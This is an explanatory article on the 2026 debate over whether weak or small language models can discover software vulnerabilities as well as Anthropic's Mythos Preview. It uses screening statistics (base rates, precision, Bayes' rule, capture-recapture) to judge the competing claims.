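# Recognising a software flaw and finding one: base rates, screening cascades and claims about weak AI models

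## What was claimed about small models and the flaws that Mythos found?

A software vulnerability is a flaw that someone could use to make a program do something its owner does not allow, such as crash on command or give a stranger control of the machine. An exploit is a working input or program that takes advantage of the flaw. Many vulnerabilities never have an exploit written for them, because turning a mistake into a reliable attack is a different kind of work from noticing it.

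Programmers divide the text of a program into functions, which are named blocks of code that each do one job, such as checking the length of an incoming message. A file may hold anywhere from a few functions to hundreds, and a codebase is all the files behind a program. *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), a test by the code-scanner company Semgrep, covered eleven web applications with a total of about 7,000 files and more than 800,000 lines. Almost every function in a codebase like that is sound, so finding a vulnerability means getting to the right place as well as recognising what is wrong there. In spring 2026, people argued publicly over whether small, cheap language models, which can often recognise a flaw, can also find one.

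### Anthropic's announcement

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, and restricted access to selected organisations. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found zero-days, flaws that nobody was known to have noticed before, in every major operating system and web browser. They tested it on zero-days because a model cannot have memorised a flaw that no one has described. The oldest flaw was 27 years old and was in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

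Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview wrote working exploits far more often than its earlier model, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

Anthropic said it was limiting access so that the people who maintain critical software could fix its flaws before models of similar skill became widely available, which it expected to happen. It set up a programme for this called Project Glasswing, which had about 50 partners by 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company was still withholding such models from the public at that point because, it said, no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

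Outsiders could check very little of this in April. Over 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched, so Anthropic did not publish their details. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some claims hard to verify. They published cryptographic fingerprints of some withheld documents so that readers could later confirm that Anthropic had them at the time.

### AISLE's reply

AISLE, a start-up whose software finds and patches vulnerabilities, replied the next day. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, cut out the relevant code and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight recognised a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, but only one recovered the whole of the OpenBSD flaw. Fort concluded that "the moat is the system, not the model". A moat is a lasting advantage over competitors. The system is everything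 around the model: the software that picks which code to examine, the checks on the model's answers, and the security expertise that went into both. Engineers often call the software part a scaffold.

A small model has relatively few parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The smallest model in Fort's test has about 20 billion parameters, uses 3.6 billion at a time, and cost $0.11 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the parameters, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot see how it is used. Some open-weight models are large. DeepSeek R1, which Fort also tested, has 671 billion parameters. A weak model is small or cheap and much less capable than the strongest models of its date, and many weak models are open-weight.

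If models that anyone can download find the same flaws, Anthropic's policy of withholding Mythos gives defenders little or no extra time.

Fort also argued on economic grounds that cheap models can examine everything, whereas the owner of an expensive model has to guess where to point it. In Fort's comparison, a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere will find more than one brilliant detective who has to guess where to look. The comparison leaves out how often the cheap models would flag sound code. Fort acknowledges that a tool that flags everything is useless at scale, but answers that the system around the model filters out the mistakes.

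### Recognition and discovery

Fort separates the work into five jobs:

- **Scanning:** going through a large codebase to decide which functions deserve a look.
- **Detection:** seeing what is wrong, given the right code.
- **Triage and verification:** discarding false alarms, then establishing by reproduction or expert review that the remaining ones are real, and how serious.
- **Patching:** repairing the flaw correctly.
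- **Exploitation:** building a working attack.

Giving a model the flawed function tests detection. (Fort also asked the models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but had none of them build and run anything.) A model that succeeds at detection under those conditions has shown *recognition*, which means correctly saying that a piece of code is flawed when someone has already picked it out. *Discovery* means finding and confirming a previously unknown flaw in a whole codebase without being told where to look. It requires scanning, detection, triage and verification to all work on the same target.

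Fort acknowledged in the post that the experiments did not test discovery across a whole codebase, that the models often got contextual hints, and that their scores are an upper bound on how well they would do in an autonomous scan. The argument therefore depends on the claim that a well-designed scaffold gives the model the same kind of isolated code.

That claim is partly right. Software can split any codebase into functions and give each one to a cheap model. The model will then receive the flawed function, but also all the sound ones, which it must not flag. The hints are harder to justify, because a hint that fits the flaw usually comes from someone who already knows the flaw.

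Anthropic's own accounts show how large the gap between recognising a flaw and finding one can be. Carlini and colleagues spent just under $20,000 on about a thousand runs over OpenBSD. Those runs produced several dozen other findings, but the single run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50. They point out that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could know beforehand which run would succeed. A recognition test is rather like that one run without all the others. Mythos had some help too, because Anthropic's scaffold started each run on a particular file.

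Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), published on 17 April, made the objection most strongly. It claimed that discovery is "orders of magnitude harder than verification", where verification means reproducing somebody else's finding. Semgrep tested five models, three of them flagship models from large American companies, on two of the flaws that Mythos found. The models did much worse when given the whole file than when given only the flawed function. It is believable that discovery is harder, but eight runs per model on two flaws cannot measure a difference of "orders of magnitude". Giving the models a file that certainly contained a vulnerability was also a large hint.

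Semgrep's and Anthropic's positions are closer than their headlines suggest. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) reported in June that GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 when models were given only a prompt. Anthropic had acknowledged in May that many generally available models already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, but maintained that they miss the most sophisticated ones.

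Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, later reported that AISLE's system found six vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used data-transfer program, within days of Mythos and an OpenAI tool finding none. Unlike AISLE's earlier evidence, this result involves discovering flaws, and it supports the claim that the system matters. It provides much less evidence about weak models, because AISLE's system can use any model and, according to Fort's April post, had used Anthropic's among others.

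All three companies sell products in this field. Anthropic sells access to its models and a scanning tool, Claude Security. AISLE sells a scanner, Snapshot, and claims to be about ten times as cost-efficient as models such as Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Avast's former CEO built an AI that found every OpenSSL zero-day* (2026). Semgrep sells Multimodal, which combines rule-based analysis with a language model, and *Needles and haystacks* ends by recommending that combination. AISLE and Semgrep also have ties to Anthropic. Anthropic presents Semgrep as a customer that runs many of its AI features on Claude, and AISLE lists Anthropic among Fort's former employers. Each company had a reason to prefer the test it ran, so the design of a test deserves as much attention as the score.

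### Six measures, and two that people mix up

Judging these claims requires a few terms from the study of screening tests. Suppose a tool examines 1,000 functions, 10 of which are flawed. All the numbers in this table are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

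- **Sensitivity**, or recall, is the share of flawed items that the tool flags: 9 of 10, or 90%. "True positive rate" properly means the same thing.
- **Specificity** is the share of sound items that the tool leaves alone: 891 of 990, or 90%.
- **False-positive rate** is the share of sound items that the tool flags: 99 of 990, or 10%. It always equals one minus specificity.
- **Prevalence**, or base rate, is the share of all items that are flawed: 10 of 1,000, or 1%.
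- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that are flawed: 9 of 108, or about 8%.
- **False discovery rate** is the share of flagged items that are sound: 99 of 108, or about 92%.

The false-positive rate divides the 99 false alarms by the number of sound functions, while the false discovery rate divides them by the total number of alarms. The same tool can therefore have a false-positive rate of 10% and a false discovery rate of 92%. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities on evidence, relates the two rates through prevalence. A test that shows a model only flawed functions leaves the "Sound" column empty, so it can measure only sensitivity from the list.

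Companies in this field often write "false positive rate" when they mean false discovery rate, as Semgrep did in its 2025 test. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reported 330 vulnerabilities in the eleven applications, and Semgrep's reviewers judged 46 of them real. Semgrep called this a 14% true positive rate and an 86% false positive rate, but these figures are the precision and the false discovery rate. Semgrep could not have calculated sensitivity, because nobody knows how many flaws the applications contain, and it acknowledged that it had no accurate way to count the misses. The actual false positive rate depends on what counts as one item. If the item is a file, and each of the 284 wrong reports concerns one file, the tool wrongly flagged at most about 4% of the roughly 7,000 files.

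Semgrep's later writing is more careful. Its *3.5x more true positives* (2026) scores tools on precision and recall, and uses both terms correctly. AISLE advertises a "false positive rate under 5%" for Snapshot, but The Next Web's report does not say 5% of what. If fewer than 5% of the flaws Snapshot reports are false, the product is very good. If it wrongly flags 5% of sound functions, a codebase with 100,000 sound functions (again an assumption) would produce 5,000 false alarms. AISLE presumably means the share of reported flaws, but a buyer should ask which measure it uses.

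### The figures that Anthropic left out

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay of 17 April, the security writer Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained that the public could not tell how often Mythos flagged sound code. Anthropic had said that its contractors reviewed 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. That figure doesn't measure the rate of false alarms, and the reports had already been through Anthropic's triage. Schneier and Lie wanted the error rate in the model's unfiltered output.

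Carlini and colleagues had given part of an answer. When a flaw corrupts a program's memory, an automatic tool can confirm it by detecting the corruption as the program runs. Using this check, they had found no false positives in FFmpeg, a video-processing library. That result covers only the reports that passed the check.

Anthropic's May update reported that reviewers, nearly all of them from independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 findings in open-source projects that Mythos had rated high or critical, and that 1,587 of them (90.6%) were real. That is good precision, equivalent to a false discovery rate of 9.4%. The figure still does not describe the unfiltered output, because the procedure that Carlini and colleagues set out in April included a final pass in which the model screened its own reports. It also does not show how many flaws Mythos missed.

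Schneier's view hardened over the following weeks. In May, in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, he granted that Mythos was very good at finding vulnerabilities but held that other models were too, and suggested that the cost of running it was a motive for the limited release. By 8 June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) wrote that the belief that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models "is just not true", and again objected that Anthropic would not release details.

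The complaint about missing data is fair, but the same gap makes such a flat denial hard to support. The May essay offered two pieces of evidence that other models are as good. The first was that AISLE had "reproduced" Anthropic's results with smaller models. This goes further than Fort's post, which says explicitly that the tests do not show open models discovering the FreeBSD flaw and building an attack on their own. The second was a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is comparable to Mythos. GPT-5.5 was one of the strongest models on sale at the time, so that finding doesn't show what a model with 3.6 billion active parameters can do in a codebase where nobody has pointed out where the flaw is.

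## How much does one alarm mean when flaws are rare?

How seriously to take an alarm depends on the tool's sensitivity, how often it flags sound code, and how much sound code there is to flag. A sensitivity of 90% is not enough on its own, because a model that answered "vulnerable" at random nine times in ten, whatever the code, would score the same.

### Counting the alarms

Suppose a codebase has 1,000,000 functions, of which 100 are flawed, and a tool examines each function once. The tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. All four numbers are assumptions and describe no real product. The prevalence of one flawed function in 10,000 is a round figure, and the real prevalence is hard to estimate.

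The tool flags 90 of the 100 flawed functions. It also flags 5% of the 999,900 sound functions, which is 49,995. Of its 50,085 alarms, 90 are real, so its precision is about 0.18%, or roughly one real flaw in every 556 alarms.

The same tool would raise 450 true alarms and 25 false ones on a test set of 1,000 functions, half of them flawed, giving it a precision of about 95%. Its precision is higher here only because the test set has one sound function for every flawed one, while the codebase has 9,999.

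*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision and recall for detecting rare events, but warns that both can mislead if rare cases are overrepresented in the test data. It also recommends discussing false positives in light of how common harmless cases are, to show how much work the false alarms would create. A tool reported to have 95% precision on such test data would not worry a buyer, but it could still raise 50,000 false alarms per million functions.

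The size of the codebase cancels out of the calculation, which leaves a general formula:

> precision = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ [(prevalence × sensitivity) + ((1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)]

This calculation uses Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of an alarm given a flaw (90% here) into the probability of a flaw given an alarm (0.18%). Confusing the two probabilities, or ignoring prevalence when converting one into the other, is the base-rate fallacy.

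### The same sum in odds

The arithmetic is easier with odds, the ratio of flawed items to sound ones. Before any alarm, the odds that a function in the example is flawed are 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999. Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, gives the rule for medical studies that the odds afterwards equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, here 90% ÷ 5% = 18. An alarm therefore raises the odds from 1 to 9,999 to 18 to 9,999, the same ratio as 90 real alarms to 49,995 false ones. In the half-flawed test set, an alarm raises the odds from 1 to 1 to 18 to 1, or about a 95% chance that the function is flawed.

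This form separates the tool's contribution (the 18) from the code's (the 1 to 9,999). *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem* (Vrieze, 2016), a set of teaching slides, compares the results of one diagnostic test in two clinics. The test has a sensitivity of 87.5% and a specificity of 90%, so its likelihood ratio is 8.75 in both. In the first clinic, 1% of patients have the disorder, and a patient who tests positive has about an 8% chance of having it. In the second, 25% have the disorder, and the chance after a positive test is 74%.

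When flaws are rare, precision rises almost in proportion to prevalence. If the million functions contained 1,000 flaws instead of 100, precision would rise from 0.18% to about 1.8%. So even if the assumed prevalence were ten times too low, about 98% of alarms would still be false.

### What good precision would take

An alarm has an even chance of being real if the likelihood ratio is 9,999, which offsets the starting odds of 1 to 9,999. With a sensitivity of 90%, that requires a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, or 9 in 100,000. At that rate, the tool would raise about 90 false alarms alongside its 90 true ones. The assumed false-positive rate of 5% is more than 500 times higher.

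This table keeps the million functions and the 100 flaws, and varies the two error rates. All the inputs are again assumptions.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Precision at 90% sensitivity | Precision at 100% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.18% | 0.20% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 8% | 9% |
| 0.009% | about 90 | 50% | 53% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 90% | 91% |

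Perfect sensitivity would hardly improve precision, because it would add only 10 real alarms to the existing 50,085. Halving the false-positive rate removes about 25,000 false alarms and doubles the precision. More generally, a tool with 90% sensitivity can increase its likelihood ratio by at most a ninth by catching more flaws, but there is no limit to how much it can increase the ratio by raising fewer false alarms.

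That matters for the dispute over small models. Cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 3% improves precision more than raising the share of flaws a model recognises from 70% to 100%, and a test on flawed code alone can't measure the false-positive rate. Sensitivity still matters a great deal to anyone worried about the flaws a tool misses, but that is a separate question from whether to believe its alarms.

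### Rare conditions in the clinic

Psychologists ran into this problem in the 1950s. Rosen (1954), in *Detection of Suicidal Patients*, used suicide to illustrate the limits of predicting any infrequent event. Meehl and Rosen (1955) treated the problem more fully in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. They argued that a psychological test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than a clinician could make from the base rates alone. They found most published tests difficult or impossible to judge by that standard, partly because base rates were "virtually never reported".

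Meehl and Rosen also observed that clinicians tended to treat a sign's sensitivity as if it were its predictive accuracy, according to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, a later paper in *Psychological Science*. A reader who takes a 90% score on flawed functions to mean that 90% of alarms will be real makes the same mistake.

Meehl's *Wanted—A Good Cookbook* (1956) restated the results as rules that need only school algebra. The first rule is that a positive result is more likely right than wrong only if the odds of the condition in the population exceed the false-positive rate divided by the sensitivity. Meehl's example is a test that detects 80% of brain-damaged patients, with 15% false positives, in a population where one patient in ten has brain damage. Among 1,000 patients, the test would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 135, so a clinician who diagnosed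 brain damage from a positive result would be wrong more often than right. The same rule, applied to the million functions, again gives the limit of 9 in 100,000.

Another of Meehl's rules is that a valid test can increase total errors when the condition is rare. Suppose a sign picks out 85% of psychotic patients and 15% of the others, and 10% of the patients are psychotic. In a group of 1,000, the sign produces 150 errors, made up of 15 misses and 135 false alarms. Calling nobody psychotic produces only 100. Improving a test can also increase total errors. Meehl describes an improvement that lets an index detect an extra 20% of schizophrenic patients but raises its false-positive rate by 5 percentage points. If 10% of patients are schizophrenic, this change produces 20 more correct diagnoses and 45 more wrong ones per 1,000 patients.

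By this count, the imaginary code scanner does worse than someone who declares every function sound without reading any. The scanner makes 50,005 mistakes in a million functions. The person makes 100 and is right 99.99% of the time, but finds no vulnerabilities. The comparison treats a missed vulnerability and a wasted check as equally bad, which few people in security would accept. Meehl recognised this problem and noted that anyone willing to say how many errors of one kind they would tolerate to avoid one of the other can put that ratio into the rules.

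Meehl also knew of an outpatient clinic that had treated about 5,000 patients over eight years, none of whom had died by suicide. Every warning from a suicide indicator there would have been a false alarm. Meehl called it absurd to suppose that the indicators were close to infallible, and unless they were, it was doubtful that scoring them was a good use of psychologists' skilled time.

### Axelsson's intrusion alarms

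Stefan Axelsson, then at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, brought the argument into computer security by applying it to intrusion detection systems, which search records of computer and network activity for signs of an attack. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit how well such systems perform. A longer version appeared in a journal in 2000.

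Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (journal version) begins with a medical example. A test is 99% accurate on both the sick and the healthy, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. The million-function example has the same prevalence, so a scanner with 99% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would also be right about once in a hundred alarms.

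Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. It produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. That makes 20 relevant records in a million, a prevalence of 2 in 100,000. (These are Axelsson's assumptions, chosen as reasonable because real figures were hard to get.)

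- With perfect detection and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of alarms are real.
- With detection at a more realistic 70% and the same false-positive rate, about 58% are real.
- With perfect detection and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real.

Lowering the detection rate by 30 percentage points, from the first case to the second, reduces the share of alarms that are real by only 8 points. Raising the false-positive rate a hundredfold reduces that share from 66% to 2%. Axelsson groups the day's records into 100,000 events of ten records each. In the last case, a security officer would get 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Axelsson writes that by then "no one will care less when the alarm goes off".

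The weakest part of Axelsson's analysis is its estimate of how many false alarms people will tolerate, as Axelsson more or less concedes. Nobody had run experiments on this in intrusion detection, so Axelsson borrowed from studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. Those studies suggested that most people would have lost faith in a device well before half its alarms were false. Axelsson calls that proportion "a 50% false alarm rate". It is a false discovery rate, but the paper, which is the standard warning about these two quantities, had earlier used "false alarm rate" for the false-positive rate.

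Axelsson also compared the requirement with published tests of real detectors. Several had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. At those rates, between about one in ten and one in a thousand alarms in the imagined installation would be real. Some other detectors came close to meeting the requirement, including the best performer in an evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency. Axelsson left open whether those results would hold in the field, and stressed that nobody had proved that detectors could not meet the requirement.

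More than twenty years later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still had false-positive rates of around 1 in 100, with a rare exception reaching 1 in 1,000.

The arithmetic of intrusion detection applies fully to code scanning, but Axelsson's point about exhausted operators applies only in part. An intrusion detector produces new alarms every day, and someone must answer them while an attack may be under way. A scan of a codebase produces its alarms once, and people can check them later.

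### What low precision leaves open

The tool's precision is only 0.18%, but its 50,085 alarms cover about 5% of the code and include 90 of the 100 flaws. A reviewer would need to check about 556 flagged functions for each flaw found, compared with about 10,000 functions picked at random from the whole codebase.

Whether finding one flaw justifies 556 checks depends on how much effort each check takes and how valuable the finding is. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious commands that raised far more false alarms than its developers expected, which they traced to the base-rate fallacy. They acknowledged that many false alarms can hide the real ones, but still thought it better to have analysts sift through them than to make the detector less sensitive and risk missing an attack.

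Vrieze uses invented costs to show how much such a decision can depend on them. In the example, a patient has a 1% risk of suicide. If an unnecessary hospital stay costs 100 units and a death that a stay would have prevented costs 225, the expected cost is 99 for admitting the patient and 2.25 for not admitting them. If the costs are instead 1 and 1,000 and the risk is still 1%, admitting the patient has the lower expected cost, at 0.99 against 10.

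The formula also describes a single test with a yes-or-no result. Real tools can often rank their alarms, and a reviewer who starts with the most suspicious may do much better than one in 556. A second check on the flagged functions would multiply the odds again, by an amount that depends on how much its mistakes overlap with the first test's. Fort's reply that the system around a small model filters out its errors concerns these later checks, so it can't be refuted by the calculation for a single alarm.

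A tool's error rates also depend on its threshold for flagging code as suspicious. A stricter threshold lowers both the false-positive rate and the sensitivity, so the same tool can have many combinations of the two. Axelsson illustrates a very lenient threshold with a rule that calls everything with a large red nose a clown. The rule catches every clown but also misclassifies Rudolph the reindeer as one.

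The unit of counting mattered for Semgrep's figures, and it was a problem for Axelsson's log records too. If a tool wrongly flags 5% of sound functions, and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 64% of files that contain 20 sound functions. Its false-positive rate for those files is therefore 64% when counted by file, rather than 5%.

A single false-positive rate averages over very different kinds of code. Some sound functions look dangerous, for instance because they handle memory directly or are the repaired version of a flawed one. Others are so simple that hardly any tool would flag them. Suppose that 10,000 of the sound functions in the example look dangerous, and that the tool flags 40% of them but only 0.1% of the rest. It then raises about 4,990 false alarms, an overall rate of 0.5%. A tester who had measured the tool only on the dangerous-looking code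 and put 40% into the formula would have predicted about 400,000 false alarms, about 80 times the actual number.

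## How common are vulnerabilities in real code?

The million-function example used an assumed rate of one flawed function in 10,000. That assumption is hard to replace with a measurement, partly because the same code can have several prevalences at once.

The rate of vulnerabilities in a program depends on whether you count lines, functions or files. A hypothetical codebase with 1,000,000 lines, 40,000 functions and 2,000 files contains 20 vulnerabilities, each confined to one line of a different file. One line in 50,000 (0.002%), one function in 2,000 (0.05%) and one file in 100 (1%) is therefore flawed.

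The number of flaws in a program can differ from the number of flawed functions. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) traced 248 bugs to only 154 functions. Some flaws don't belong to any one function. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) could not always find a single function responsible for a race condition, where the outcome depends on the timing of two operations.

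People also disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, counts anything that allows someone to violate a security policy, and policies differ between owners. For example, a DNS server, which looks up internet addresses, may answer queries from anyone. This is correct behaviour for a public server but a vulnerability in one meant for a single company. Whether a flaw is a vulnerability also depends on the surrounding code. A function that does not check the length of its input is harmless if every caller checks it first. For that reason, *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) calls its function-level findings only "potential" vulnerabilities. Most bugs have nothing to do with security. The lead developer of curl told Michigan Public (2026) that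 about one report in ten is a vulnerability, while most of the rest are real bugs of other kinds.

### Why research datasets overstate the share

Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul, a dataset for training and testing flaw detectors. It contains 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 non-vulnerable ones, from 755 projects. Vulnerable functions make up 2.96% of the dataset, or about 29,600 per million, which is roughly 300 times the figure in the million-function example.

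Newer datasets have similar shares. *VulValidate* (2026) rechecked the labels in several older collections and ended up with 15,890 vulnerable functions out of 537,591, also 2.96%. *Beyond the Diff* (2026) has a share of 5.6%, which it calls "a realistic imbalance".

That description is doubtful, because these datasets start from commits (saved changes to a codebase) that fixed a known vulnerability. Ding and colleagues labelled the function as vulnerable before the fix, and labelled the repaired version and the untouched functions in the same commit as sound. Each of their 6,827 commits therefore supplies about one flawed function and 34 sound ones, and the 2.96% mostly reflects how many sound functions each commit contributes. The datasets exclude code in which nobody has ever fixed a vulnerability.

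Wrong labels matter less, at least in PrimeVul. Some older datasets counted every function that a fix touched as vulnerable, although developers often tidy up other code in the same commit. Only about a quarter of the "vulnerable" labels in BigVul, one of these datasets, were right. *VulValidate* confirmed 92% of the "vulnerable" labels in PrimeVul, and removing the rest would lower the share of vulnerable functions only to about 27,000 per million. A "sound" label means only that nobody fixed a flaw there in that commit, so some of the 228,800 functions labelled sound probably contain unnoticed flaws, which would raise the share.

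The choice of code is the bigger problem, and nobody has measured its effect. If code near known fixes makes up a tenth of a typical codebase and the rest has no flaws, PrimeVul's share falls from 29,600 to 2,960 per million. If that code makes up a hundredth, the share falls to 296. Both fractions are assumptions, but a range of roughly 300 to 30,000 per million is a fairer reading of PrimeVul than 29,600 alone.

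This range matters a lot when interpreting alarms. The table applies the imaginary scanner, with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, to each figure.

| Flawed functions per million | Where the figure comes from | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 56,000 | *Beyond the Diff* | 52% |
| 29,600 | PrimeVul | 35% |
| 2,960 | PrimeVul, if fixes touch a tenth of the code | 5% |
| 296 | PrimeVul, if fixes touch a hundredth | 0.5% |
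| 100 | The million-function example | 0.18% |

A developer who tested this scanner on PrimeVul would expect about one in 3 alarms to be real, but in a whole codebase the proportion could be one in 20 or one in 190.

Functions are also a poor unit for comparing projects, because they vary so much in size. *Mitigating fix reversal* (2026) calculated that functions in the longest group in PrimeVul's training data are flawed 34 times as often as those in the shortest group. A project that splits its code into many small functions will have a smaller share of flawed functions even if it is no safer.

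### Dividing known flaws by size

Another approach is to count a project's known vulnerabilities and divide by the amount of code. Software engineers were already measuring defect density this way in the 1990s, and security researchers adopted the method in the mid-2000s. The count usually comes from the CVE List, a public catalogue that gives each disclosed vulnerability its own number. According to *SoK* (2026), on 31 October 2026 the list held 304,028 records published since 2018.

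The curl project had published 188 CVEs by the time Mythos examined its code in 2026. If we assume that curl has 5,000 functions and that each flaw was in a different one, that is 37,600 flawed functions per million. This total covers curl's whole history, and its developers fixed the flaws as they learned of them, so far fewer were present on any one day.

CVE counts also depend on how hard people look. Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that the company found 75 flaws in its own products after it began using models from Anthropic and OpenAI, more than seven times its usual monthly number. Well-searched code can therefore have more CVEs but fewer remaining flaws than neglected code. Publication also lags behind discovery. By 22 May, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, Mythos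 Preview had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects, of which 88 had become published advisories.

Spring rejects density measurements altogether, arguing from Rice's theorem. The theorem implies that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour. No procedure can therefore list every flaw in every program, and Spring sees no reason to think that the supply of undiscovered flaws is limited in practice. The security writer Dan Geer, by contrast, believed that vulnerabilities were scarce enough for a single buyer to corner the market in them. If so, finding and removing them one by one would be a sensible policy.

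The theorem doesn't support so strong a conclusion. We can infer little about how many flaws one program has from a limit on procedures that must work for all programs. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) offers a proof that vulnerabilities across all software are infinite, but explicitly states that this doesn't make them infinite in any individual program. The share of flawed functions also has an upper limit, since a codebase has a finite number of functions. Spring's point about policies is harder to answer, because we can't measure that share until someone has decided what counts as a flaw.

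### Estimating what nobody has found

Ecologists use capture-recapture to estimate the size of a population they can't count. They catch some animals, tag them, release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have tags, the first catch probably took about half of the population.

Two people searching the same code can stand in for the two catches. Suppose that one finds 30 flaws, the other finds 20, and 10 are on both lists (all assumptions). The first searcher found half of the second searcher's flaws, so the estimate is that the first found half of all the flaws, and that there are 60. In general:

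> estimated total = (first searcher's finds × second searcher's finds) ÷ finds in common

Together, the two searchers have found 40 different flaws, so the formula implies another 20 that neither has found. It assumes that the searchers work independently, that every flaw is equally easy to find, and that every flaw listed is real. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces the method's use in software inspection to Eick and colleagues, who treated each inspector's list of defects as a catch in 13 reviews of requirements and designs. They did not know the true number of defects in any review, so they could not check their estimates against it, as is usual where such estimates are most needed.

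### Echo's three models

In November 2026 Echo, a company that sells security-hardened software, published a test that suits this method. Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on three widely used open-source projects. *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) reports that the models used the same scaffold and that each ran once per project.

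The three models raised 446 findings. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that Echo removed repeats, false positives, documented behaviour and problems that an attacker could not reach. That left 121 distinct issues. According to Echo's press release, carried in IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), 100 of these issues were found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

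Those counts allow a rough estimate. The three models made 143 detections in total (100 + 40 + 3), or 47.7 each on average. Each of the 20 issues found by two models counts as one match between a pair, and the issue found by all three counts as three, which makes 23 matches, or 7.7 per pair. The formula then gives 47.7 × 47.7 ÷ 7.7, or about 296 issues. On this estimate, the models together missed about 175 issues, and each model found about 16% on average.

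The averages don't show the differences between the models. Mythos had the most validated findings. If we assume, for illustration, that the three totals were 80, 40 and 23, the estimate would be 259.

In Echo's results, GLM-5.3 found validated issues that Mythos missed, and it cost about $22 to run, against $303 for Mythos. If Mythos's detection rate is as low as 16% and the models search independently, Mythos will miss 84% of whatever GLM-5.3 finds, even if Mythos is much better overall. The result therefore shows that a second model is worth running, but it doesn't show that the two are equally good.

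### What could be wrong with the estimate

False alarms raise the estimate, because a false alarm from only one model adds to that model's total without adding a match. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused"* calculates the effect when one list is complete and correct. False entries on the other list then multiply the estimate by one over that list's precision, so the estimate doubles if half the entries are false.

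Echo's 121 issues include some false alarms. The models rated 55 of the issues high or critical, and Echo tried to exploit all 55. Smith reports that 31 kept their rating, 11 did less damage than their rating implied, and 13 didn't work. At the same rate, about 29 of all 121 would be false alarms. The table assumes that every false alarm is among the 100 single-model findings.

| False alarms among the 100 | Real issues found | Estimated total | Still unseen |
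|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 121 | 296 | 175 |
| 29 | 92 | 188 | 96 |
| 50 | 71 | 125 | 54 |

Removing a quarter of the findings cuts the estimate of unseen issues by almost half. The figure of 29 is uncertain because the less severe findings may have a different error rate. A failed attack also doesn't prove that a flaw isn't real, especially since GLM-5.3 wrote the test attacks and was the least reliable of the three at judging what an attacker could exploit.

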